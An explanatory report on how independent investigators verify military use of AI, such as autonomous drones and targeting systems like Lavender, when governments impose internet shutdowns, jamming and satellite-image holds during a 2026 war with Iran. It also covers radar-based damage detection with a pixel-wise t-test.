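# How outsiders verify military use of AI when information is restricted or disputed

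## What outside observers try to establish

Outside verification of military AI means finding out, independently of either side, what happened in an attack or weapons test and what part AI played in it. United Nations investigators, treaty organisations, human rights groups and journalists all do this work. They seldom get help from the forces they investigate, and they often face obstruction. Armies jam radio signals, governments disconnect the internet, satellite companies hold back images, and the parties publish contradictory accounts. Many of the investigators' methods predate AI, and they have long been able to show that a bombing took place and whose bomb it was. With military AI, they also have to establish how the attacker chose the target and whether a person or a program made the choice, which is harder.

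The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses "military AI" broadly to cover autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Someone investigating an attack cares mainly about software inside the weapon and software that recommends targets to people.

### Two kinds of military AI

Software in a weapon can find a target or follow one. One drone may use a camera and software to stay pointed at a moving truck after its operator loses the radio link. Another may search an area and pick out the truck on its own. Only the second drone is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the Pentagon's definition as the model of this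 view. That definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they can strike without the operator.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors detect a match with a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who launched it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A weapon can fit this description without using AI, as a landmine does. A missile that only locks on to a target a person has already picked does not fit it, even if its software is sophisticated.

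The definition of an autonomous weapon is still disputed. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Lundgren and Wood think this too broad, since a system built only to destroy equipment can also kill people with falling debris. States had argued over the same words the year before. India, Japan and Singapore wanted identification listed alongside selection and engagement, to keep weapons such as guided missiles out of the talks, while most other states held that selecting a target already includes identifying it, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) adds that autonomy comes in degrees and that no accepted benchmark exists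 for deciding whether a particular device is a fully autonomous weapon. Competent investigators could therefore agree on every component of a wrecked weapon and still classify it differently.

Some weapons also switch from operator control to autonomy in flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, which takes over when electronic warfare cuts the link to the operator. One Ukrainian manufacturer, TAF Drones, sells a module for this purpose. An operator may fly such a drone all the way to the target in one attack, and the same drone may finish another attack on its own.

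A decision-support system combines data and recommends targets or actions to people, who have the final say. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon acts only while the attack is under way. Decision-support systems can help from the target list onwards, but Blanchard and Bruun judge that their use in setting goals is still more an aspiration than a reality. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) calls decision-support systems fully integrated into current conflicts.

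Israel's Lavender is the best-known case. It uses phone and messaging records, social media connections and changes of address to give each person a risk score, and it flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a person approves every strike. Wood and colleagues point out that most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence analysts who talked to reporters.

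If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it, which people are likely to do because they tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement (automation bias). One piece of equipment can serve as either. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which leaves the decision to fire to its operator in manual mode but engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Evidence that a Patriot fired therefore doesn't establish which mode it was in.

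### Who investigates, and with what powers

A third party here means an observer outside the conflict or the test. The most official third parties are UN bodies. The UN's Human Rights Council appoints fact-finding missions to investigate abuses, and its Security Council appoints panels of experts to monitor sanctions such as arms embargoes. Both can ask governments for documents and visits, but neither can force open a military base or a computer server on its own. Fact-finding missions commonly use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below the proof needed for a criminal conviction. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reported that the mission on Iran used those words in September 2026 when it accused the United States of war crimes. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes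 in Iran* linked that finding to a strike on a school in the city of Minab.

Treaty organisations can have rights of entry because states grant them in advance. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites and measure the material there. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged chemical attacks. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors, but it cannot send inspectors until the treaty enters into force.

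Their two methods are on-site inspection and remote monitoring. In on-site inspection, inspectors visit a site to examine equipment, take samples and question staff. In remote monitoring, instruments such as satellites, seismic stations or sealed cameras send back data without an inspector present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a way to give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. No treaty organisation has comparable rights to inspect or monitor autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree even to negotiate a binding treaty.

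Non-governmental groups and news organisations can start investigating without a mandate, but they have no right of entry anywhere. They rely on witnesses, leaks and open-source investigation, which uses material anyone can obtain, such as videos, commercial satellite images and public records. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare* advises reporters to begin with the harm and work backwards to the systems behind it, through procurement files, cloud-computing contracts and supply chains.

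States with large intelligence services can see far more. They have their own reconnaissance satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and arms-control treaties call the technical part of these sources "national technical means". But they keep most of what they collect secret and release what suits them. When a government says it knows who fired a missile, third parties usually cannot examine the raw data, and the government is often an ally or enemy of the accused. Good investigators treat such a statement as a lead and look for independent evidence to check it against.

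### The chain of five questions

Investigations of this kind run through five questions, and the answers get harder to reach from outside as they go on.

1. Did an event happen, and where and when?
2. Which weapon caused it, and who fired it?
3. Did AI play a part, and in what function?
4. Did a person control the attack?
5. Did the attack break a rule?

A hypothetical case shows what each involves. Two neighbouring countries are at war. At 2:40 one morning, something explodes beside a van outside a grain warehouse in a border town, and four people die. One army announces that its drone destroyed an ammunition transport. The other side says the dead were warehouse workers.

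It is fairly easy to show that an explosion happened. A resident has filmed the fire, and an investigator can match the warehouse roof and a nearby water tower in the video to satellite images, a method called geolocation. A radar satellite, which uses its own radar pulses to make images at night and through cloud, may show the damaged roof before the smoke has cleared. Hospital registers and the times of the first messages from neighbours narrow down the hour. This evidence establishes where and when the explosion happened, but not whether a drone, a mine or the van's own cargo exploded.

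To identify the weapon, the investigator looks for remnants, such as a motor, part of a wing, or a circuit board with a serial number. GIJN cites an Amnesty International investigation in Sudan that identified Chinese-made guided munitions from bomb fragments. Even if the pieces outside the warehouse match a drone that the attacking army flies, attribution (establishing who carried out the attack) takes more work, because both armies may buy the same model or fly captured ones. The army's own announcement helps, although armies have claimed successes that were not theirs.

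An explosion produces debris, heat and sound that the attacker cannot take back, but the evidence of whether AI played a part is largely in software and records that the attacker holds and can classify, alter or delete. If a drone's wreckage contains a processor powerful enough to recognise vehicles in a video image, that shows the drone could have done so, but not that the program was running during the attack. A surviving memory chip might show whether it was, if anyone can read it.

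A decision-support system may leave no physical trace at the scene of an attack. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, follows a fictional attack on a man named Christo. Software intercepts and translates his text message, matches his phone to his name and scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten. An analyst who does not speak the dialect has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. These steps exist only as data in the attacking army's network, and the crater would look the same if an officer had chosen the target using binoculars.

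*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is not yet a method for verifying AI systems equivalent to those used in nuclear arms inspections. Under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same outside but had different warheads. They could do so because a warhead is a physical object and trained experts can check one another's measurements.

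A leaked file may prove that software flagged a van as a target without showing whether the attack was under human control, meaning that a person made an informed decision about that particular attack and had the means to prevent it. An officer may have spent an hour comparing the recommendation with other intelligence, or may have approved it in ten seconds along with thirty others. To tell which, an investigator needs time-stamped logs, orders, or testimony from someone who was in the room. Proof that no AI was used would not establish human control either, since people also approve strikes carelessly without software.

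States disagree about what human control the law requires. In the UN talks, many came to favour the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard such control as an implicit requirement of the existing law of war, while the United States treats it as useful guidance on how to comply. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted that human control matters but said that each state should decide its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey denied that the agreed text required constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Two governments might therefore reach opposite verdicts even with complete logs, but better records would still narrow the dispute. The ICRC's *Working Paper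 Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve a July 2026 draft of the experts' text, which required the functioning of autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. Outsiders would not necessarily have access to the resulting records.

Whether the attack broke the law of war is a separate question. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions. Knowing whether a person or the drone chose the target does not settle the question, because a person can deliberately bomb warehouse workers and a drone can hit a real ammunition truck. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so the death toll alone does not decide it. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC holds that the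 commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. An investigator would therefore want to know what limits the commander set on the drone and what the commander knew about the people who worked at the warehouse at night.

Outsiders can obtain some of the legal evidence. Witnesses can say who the dead were, and the way a van burned can indicate whether it carried ammunition or grain. The same law applies whatever technology the attacker used, so a UN mission can sometimes find a violation without knowing what role, if any, AI played.

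## How jamming, shutdowns and withheld imagery cut off information

In a real war, the parties can cut off most of the evidence that the investigator at the grain warehouse relied on. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran, the Gulf states, Israel and the United States each restricted information in their own way, and together they used nearly every known method. Some restrictions destroy evidence, while others only delay access to it. Outsiders can often measure a restriction even when they cannot get around it.

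### Internet shutdowns

An internet shutdown is the deliberate disconnection of a country or region. The internet consists of many networks, whose routers announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. A government that controls the few companies linking a country to the outside can order them to withdraw those announcements, so that networks abroad have no route in. It can also leave the routes in place and discard most of the traffic at the border, which lets ministries, banks and favoured users stay online.

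Both methods can be detected from abroad. Public archives such as RouteViews, run by the University of Oregon, record routing announcements, so a mass withdrawal shows up within minutes. Filtering leaves the announcements unchanged, but researchers can send small test messages to thousands of addresses in the country and count the replies, as the IODA project at Georgia Tech does. They can also check how many page requests a large web company such as Cloudflare receives from the country. If the routes are intact but replies and requests collapse, somebody is probably blocking traffic. Bomb damage and power cuts also take networks offline, but usually district by district, and they rarely hit every provider in a country within the same hour. These measurements show when a place lost internet access, but not what people there would have posted.

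Iran cut off its citizens' internet access at the start of 2026, during mass protests, and the shutdown was still in force when the bombing began. Michigan Public's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026), a National Public Radio story, contrasts this with the twelve-day war of June 2025. Iranians widely reported the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites on social media during that war, and restrictions began only towards the second week, according to Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group. By May 2026, the 2026 blackout was the longest in history, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

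A comparison with the earlier war in Syria shows what investigators lost in Iran in 2026. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, recalled that in Syria a video of a barrel bomb might be on YouTube an hour after the bomb fell, and that he followed hundreds of channels. Much of the footage from Iran came through Telegram channels friendly to the government. When an American aircraft went down in the south-west of the country in early April, these channels posted pictures of the debris and the pilot's empty ejection seat. A government that decides who stays online has reason to allow pictures of a downed enemy aircraft and block pictures of a hit on its own missile base.

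People who film during an internet shutdown may keep the videos on their phones and upload them weeks later, when the connection returns. But before then, some will delete their videos for fear of a search at a checkpoint, and the authorities may clear the rubble that an investigator would want to compare with the footage.

### Arrests for filming and bans on foreign reporters

The Gulf states left the internet on but arrested people for filming. In early March Qatar's interior ministry announced more than 300 arrests for filming and spreading "misleading" information, and Abu Dhabi's police reported 375 on similar grounds. Dubai's police gave no figure. Jim Krane of Rice University told Michigan Public that the motive was partly economic, since Dubai markets itself as a safe place to live and invest. Israel set strict rules on what citizens and journalists could post.

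Arrest figures are a poor measure of how much evidence is missing. They come from the police, they mix people who filmed real strikes with people who spread rumours, and they leave out everyone who heard about the arrests and decided not to film. A few pictures still got out, including one of a wrecked American E-3 Sentry, a large radar aircraft, at an air base in Saudi Arabia.

Foreign reporters could have filled some of the gap, but Iran blocked most Western media. Unlike someone working from a video, a reporter at the scene can question witnesses separately, handle fragments and look for signs that a building had a military use. The US had also narrowed press access, and many reporters gave up their places in the Pentagon in autumn 2025 after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that they pledge not to seek information outside official briefings.

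After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Israel barred foreign journalists from entering the territory independently, though it took some in on short visits under army escort. In January 2024, Israel's Supreme Court cited security in rejecting a challenge from the Foreign Press Association. Residents and Palestinian journalists sent out a lot of video whenever the networks worked, so outsiders had far more material for geolocation than they later had from inside Iran. But they lacked foreign reporters who could examine sites independently and whom Israel would have found harder to dismiss as partisan. Local reporters took the risks, and the Committee to Protect Journalists had recorded the deaths of more than a hundred of them by the end of 2024.

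### Jamming and spoofing

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint at ground level that a small transmitter can overpower them. Jamming covers the signal with noise until the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. Either can corrupt the location tag on a phone's photograph, a ship's broadcast track or the course of an observer's drone. Some ships' crews fake their own position. Ships smuggling stolen grain often did this, and Bellingcat's researchers tracked them by finding them in frequent satellite photographs.

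Airliners provide the best public measure of interference. They use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their position for air traffic control several times a minute or more, along with codes that rate the quality of that position. One code gives the radius within which the aircraft's true position lies with 95 per cent probability. Hobbyists around the world receive and pool these broadcasts. The website GPSJAM turns them into a daily map that marks an area red if more than a tenth of the aircraft there reported poor accuracy.

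The map has gaps over war zones, where readings matter most, because airlines avoid flying there. It also shows where aircraft experienced interference, which may be far from the jammer. An aircraft ten kilometres up has a line of sight to a transmitter about 350 kilometres away, while a hill may block the signal for someone on the ground much closer. The quality code may not reveal spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a consistent false signal can report high accuracy for a wrong position. Analysts then look for impossible movements, such as an aircraft that appears to jump a hundred kilometres in a second.

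University of Waikato's *Commercial space technology is shaping the Iran war* (2026), by the law lecturer Anna Marie Brennan, describes extensive Iranian spoofing and American operations to jam and hack Iranian systems. Iran also jammed and spoofed Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, during the January protests and again during the first wave of strikes. Starlink bypasses a national shutdown because the user's terminal connects directly to a satellite. But the terminal normally uses satellite navigation to find its position and aim at the right part of the sky, so it can lose the connection if jamming blocks the navigation signal or spoofing gives it a false position.

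Outsiders have little means of measuring the jamming because only SpaceX can see the whole Starlink network. Independent readings come from terminals that still work well enough to report how much data they are losing, so the heaviest jamming produces the fewest readings. Iran also bans unlicensed terminals, so their owners have good reason to stay anonymous. Iranian forces apparently valued the service too. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites a Washington Post source who said that Starlink carried commands for troops and strike drones when the United States had disrupted other channels.

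### The hold on satellite images

Investigators could not reach the sites, so they depended on satellite pictures. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with about 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land every day and normally delivers the pictures within hours. In the first days of the war, CNN used them to show the smoking remains of an operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave the full death toll. Satellite pictures were also central to the investigation of the strike on the girls' school in Minab, which killed about 175 people. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) recounts that journalists combined them with video and concluded that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school. President Trump denied it, but news organisations later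 reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

Planet restricted access to its satellite imagery in three steps. On 6 March it imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones. *Planet Labs restricts Middle East satellite imagery* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that on 9 March Planet told customers the delay would grow to fourteen days, and that it widened the area to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April it stopped releasing images of the region. Its email to customers, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold such images voluntarily and indefinitely. The hold applied to images dating back to about 9 March, including those whose fourteen-day delay had already ended. SpaceWar reported that Planet expected the hold to last until the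 end of the conflict but offered to release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

The company said it imposed the March delays to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Recent images would also have shown Iranian forces which of their missiles had hit. The US military kept immediate access during the fourteen-day delay.

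Vantor, formerly Maxar, the other large American provider, also restricted access but attributed this to its own policy. It told Space.com, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that its controls were not a response to a specific US government request. Planet's email and Vantor's denial could both be accurate if Vantor had acted before the request arrived, and Militarnyi does date Vantor's restrictions earlier. Vantor's rules for the press were already one-sided. It acknowledged in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that it has never given news outlets images of American, NATO or allied forces. Most of the high-resolution pictures it released early in the war showed damage to Iranian sites.

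Critics accepted the case for a delay more readily than the case for an indefinite hold. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that two weeks was enough to solve the targeting problem, and guessed that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee who co-founded a non-profit satellite project, also suspected that the government wanted to limit what the public could see. Lair's argument about timing is convincing for ships, aircraft and troops, which move, but weaker for fixed targets such as radar stations, because an attacker can still use a month-old picture to decide whether to strike one again.

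However, the hold did little to keep pictures from Iran. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's images, and Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite acquired in 2024. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, some of them Chinese, soon offered pictures of the same places. Journalists and aid groups could also buy some of these, but they cost more and were updated less often.

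Late images are much more useful to investigators than none, but the delay affects what they can establish and when. The investigator Benjamin Strick says the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike are critical, while the parties' accounts are still in dispute. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that the delay mainly made his team less certain early on, so it had to qualify its findings more. Older images still helped to work out where videos were filmed, because most buildings and hills had not changed.

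Planet has since reopened at least part of its archive. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that the company had restored its Middle East pictures, including those from the blackout months. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran two days later. In November the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in The New York Times that restrictions had lasted for much of the year and had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Militarnyi's 29 November summary of their article described the restoration as partial. Pictures that Planet took during the hold may settle old disputes once they are available, but they can't replace videos that people were too afraid to film.

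### Orders and voluntary requests

American law allows the government to order companies to withhold satellite images, not just request it. Since 1992, every US company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the licence allows the government to issue such orders for reasons of national security. This power is called shutter control. The constitutional protections for the press largely don't apply, because the order goes to a satellite operator and not to a publisher.

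The US government has never formally invoked shutter control, its power to restrict commercial satellite imaging, according to CJR. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2020 the government updated its rules to limit any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". It also recognised that withholding American pictures achieves little when foreign satellites can take the same ones.

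An indefinite hold on pictures of a whole region would be hard to defend under that rule. A voluntary request avoids the problem because a company that agrees is restricting itself. A request also leaves no formal order for a court or a newspaper to examine, and officials can refuse to discuss it. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, declined to answer questions about this one.

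Planet could legally have refused, but nearly 60 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from defence and intelligence contracts. The US government regulates both Planet and Vantor and is their largest customer. Jassem argues in *Iran war has shown the world the limits of US satellite dominance* that Washington can use its influence over the companies to decide who sees images it doesn't own. That influence may grow, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

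Satellite companies had made quiet arrangements of this kind before. Planet and Maxar limited or delayed pictures of Gaza in 2023, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of pictures of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew. Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced hold by searching a company's catalogue. If Planet photographs a city almost every day and the catalogue lists nothing for three weeks of clear weather, a technical fault is unlikely to be the reason.

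The European Union handled a similar American request more openly. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) imposed a 24-hour delay on data from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, public satellites whose free images many investigators were using in place of Planet's. The decision names the United States as the requester, gives the reason and lists the coordinates. These enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometres of open water in the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Sea, although Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) described the zone as the Gulf region where the strikes were taking place. The delay therefore affected images of ships, at a time when the US Navy was blockading Iran, but not images of strikes on Iranian soil. Nobody outside the US government and the satellite companies can check its request to those companies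 in the same way.

### Monitors whose drones were jammed

Jamming hampered the monitors of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Ukraine, even though they, unlike journalists, had a right of entry. In March 2014 the OSCE's 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, agreed to send an unarmed civilian mission, with a mandate entitling it to safe access throughout the country. In the east, where Ukrainian forces were fighting Russian-backed armed groups, mines, shelling and checkpoints kept its patrols out of many places. From October 2014 the mission flew drones over areas its patrols could not reach.

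Those drones navigated by GPS, so interference could push them off course or force them to turn back. In October 2018 the mission lost a long-range drone near the Russian border on a night when the drone had been watching a convoy of trucks. France and Germany said the evidence pointed to Russia and the groups it backed, but the mission did not say who was responsible. In April 2021, as Russia massed troops near Ukraine, interference prevented a long-range drone from taking off.

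The mission's daily reports described such episodes as signal interference "assessed as caused by probable jamming". They gave the drone's location and noted that the source of the interference could be kilometres away in any direction. This wording separated the recorded loss of signal from its inferred cause. It also did not identify who was responsible, which one drone's receiver could not establish.

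Interference also affected the mission's best-known statistic, its count of ceasefire violations. Monitors recorded more than 400,000 in 2017, counting each explosion, shot or burst of fire that patrols heard or cameras detected. If a camera failed or a patrol had to turn back, the count for that place could drop while the shooting continued. The daily reports therefore listed blocked patrols and drone interference alongside the violations, so readers could see where the monitors had been unable to look. The mission ended in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion, because Russia refused to renew its mandate.

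### Why fewer reports need not mean fewer attacks

The number of attacks that outsiders know about depends on how many took place and what share people managed to report. Suppose that 100 strikes hit a province in one month and outsiders learn of 80. The next month there are 150 strikes, but the internet is down and outsiders learn of only 60. Reports have fallen by a quarter even though strikes have risen by half, so anyone who treated the reports as a full count would wrongly conclude that the fighting was easing.

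Restrictions can also hide more about one side than the other. Early in the war, the images available from Vantor tended to show damage to Iran, while Iran published satellite images of its successful strikes on American bases. The Washington Post checked the Iranian images against older Planet images and European ones, and counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Iran was eager to publicise its successes, but its release still left out ten of the structures.

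Statisticians can sometimes compare independent lists of strikes to estimate how many are missing from both. If one group records 60 strikes, another records 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that a strike's presence on one list does not make it more likely to be on the other. A shutdown breaks that assumption because both groups then rely on the same few towns that still have a connection. Their lists overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also misses strikes in villages that nobody can reach, since these cannot appear on either list.

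Jamming can also bias estimates of how often AI guides attacks. Some drones switch to "last mile" autonomy when jammed, so attacks in heavily jammed areas are more likely than others to end under software guidance. Observers' drones also fail there, and location tags become unreliable. The best-documented attacks may therefore come disproportionately from places where operators kept their link to the drone, and a count based on them would understate how often software guided the final approach.

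## Detecting attacks from a distance with radar, heat and seismic sensors

Radar satellites, heat-detecting satellites and seismometers keep recording when nobody near an explosion can post a video. Engineers designed most of them for other work, such as tracking sea ice, forest fires and earthquakes, and much of their data is free. Investigators could therefore use them instead when Planet's pictures of Iran stopped.

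### Comparing radar echoes before and after a date

The European Union's Sentinel-1 satellites send microwave pulses at the ground and record how strongly each patch reflects them. In the images most investigators use, each pixel covers ten metres by ten. A standing house appears bright because its wall and the street form a corner that reflects the pulse straight back to the satellite. When the house collapses, the pixel usually darkens because rubble scatters the pulse in all directions. A flat-roofed warehouse can appear brighter after it collapses, since the intact roof reflects the pulse away from the satellite and the broken roof sends part of it back.

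Rain, snow and parked lorries also change the echo, so comparing one picture from before an attack with one from after it is unreliable. Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College London, uses many pictures instead. His method, the pixel-wise t-test, measures whether a pixel's average brightness has shifted by more than its usual ups and downs would explain. An early version of the work, *Pixel-Wise T-Test* (2023), gives the formula:

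t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ is the pixel's average brightness before the chosen date and x̄₂ is its average afterwards. The standard deviations s₁ and s₂ measure how much the brightness varied in each period, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images.

Suppose a pixel averaged −8 decibels in 12 images before a war and −10 decibels in 4 images since it began, with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods. The difference is 2 and the denominator is √(1/12 + 1/4), or about 0.58, so t is about 3.5. With 16 images, an unchanged pixel would give a t above 3 or below −3 by chance only about 1% of the time, so this pixel is worth a closer look. If the pixel were in a busy port and its standard deviation were 3, the same drop would give a t of only about 1.2, and an analyst would ignore it.

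The full method, in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024), compares about 30 images from the year before the fighting with about 5 from a two-month period afterwards. It computes four t values for each pixel, because the satellites pass in two directions and record the echo in two polarisations (orientations of the wave). It then takes the largest of the four, ignoring the sign, and averages these values over each building's outline. Using the largest value catches more damage but also raises more false alarms. If a single test exceeds the threshold by chance 1% of the time, at least one of four independent tests will exceed it about 4% of the time.

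### How often the radar test is right

Ballinger evaluated the t-test on 633,199 buildings in twelve cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq, using damage labels that UN analysts had assigned by hand from sharper images. His main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher value than a randomly chosen undamaged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The t-test scored 0.88 in Ukraine, 0.81 in Gaza and 0.78 across all twelve cities. With a single threshold for every city, it detected 73 per cent of the damage the UN analysts had labelled, but only 40 per cent of what it flagged matched their labels.

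Most of the false detections were near real damage, at a median distance of 31 metres. A quarter of the buildings were smaller than one pixel, so a destroyed house can easily make its neighbour look damaged. Some of the detections may also have been correct. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) objects that Ballinger counted every building without a UN label as intact, although the UN's analysts could have missed damage, or it could have happened after their image was taken. In those cases, the test counted a detection as an error and a miss as a correct result.

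Most detections can also be wrong even when the AUC is high. In the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk, the UN labelled only about 30 of 27,497 buildings as damaged. The documentation for Ballinger's software, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, gives an AUC of 0.93 there, the highest of any city, yet fewer than 3 per cent of the detections were correct. When almost every building is intact, even a small error rate produces more false detections than there are damaged buildings. In Gaza, where more than half the buildings were damaged by May 2024, 70 per cent of detections were correct.

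Results also depend on how analysts set up the test. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, ran the test on seven Ukrainian cities with Ballinger's labels and got an average AUC of 0.66, compared with about 0.78 in Ballinger's own results for those cities. The Polish team used a single orbital track for each city where it could. This avoids errors from mixing viewing angles but leaves fewer images, which may explain part of the gap. Adding data from AlphaEarth, an AI model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each place, raised the average only to 0.68.

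Other methods use the timing of the returning radar wave as well as its strength. A building that has not moved returns almost the same wave pattern on each pass, so a sudden loss of this similarity, called coherence, suggests damage. LMU's *Using public satellite imagery* describes such a method, which also compares each pixel with its normal pattern. Coherence reveals smaller changes than brightness does, but the processing Ballinger describes coarsens the image to 40-metre pixels, which were larger than 98 per cent of the buildings in his test.

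### Bellingcat's damage map of Iran and the Gulf

On 7 April 2026, three days after Planet's indefinite hold began, Bellingcat released a free map of probable damage in Iran and the Gulf that uses Ballinger's test. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* explains that a user can click on any pixel to see its past echoes and the range that contained 99 per cent of them before the war. The echoes from one warehouse in south-western Tehran fell consistently outside that range from 14 March. By then the method had also scored an AUC of 0.87 in a larger test on more than two million buildings in 30 cities.

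Bellingcat used the map to find clusters of apparent damage at a Revolutionary Guard barracks in Tehran, an air base near Karaj and the Khojir missile complex. The map also showed damage from Iranian attacks, including a warehouse at Al Udeid air base in Qatar and a fuel tank at the port of Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. Bellingcat checked the radar results for several of these sites against ordinary pictures from Sentinel-2.

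Bellingcat warns that a high damage score is not proof and that users should look for other images or geolocated videos. New radar data arrive only once or twice a week. Damage has to be fairly large to show up on the map, so a drone that hits the side of a high-rise may leave no mark. Bellingcat looked for likely military targets by comparing clusters of damage with public maps. That is a sensible start, but investigators who search only this way will also bias their results, because they will confirm more hits on barracks than on ordinary streets.

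The Kremenchuk problem applies to Iran as well. Jamon Van Den Hoek, who separately analyzed the damage, told The Jerusalem Post that there was "really no frontline" and that damage had appeared in different corners of Iran at once. When strikes are scattered across mostly intact cities, the map can be used to find places to check, but adding up its detections would give a poor count of damaged buildings.

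Motoyama (本山, 2026), in *シャッターコントロールを超えて* ("Beyond Shutter Control"), tested a simplified version of the method at three places in Iran for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. At two of them, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had already identified damage in commercial pictures taken before the restrictions. In the port of Bandar Abbas, the radar test found a group of four bombed buildings but missed two burning ships. A lost ship barely stands out because the pixels at berths vary a lot even in peacetime, as ships come and go.

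At Konarak, the test matched known damage to naval buildings, a drone store and hardened aircraft shelters, which often stay standing when hit. But it also flagged a patch of desert or scrub with no visible target. On Kharg Island, it flagged a few oil tanks after an American attack in April, although the attack reportedly avoided oil facilities and Motoyama found no Iranian reports of serious damage to them. The tanks' roofs float on the oil, so a change in the oil level could alter the echo without any attack, as could new air-defence equipment nearby.

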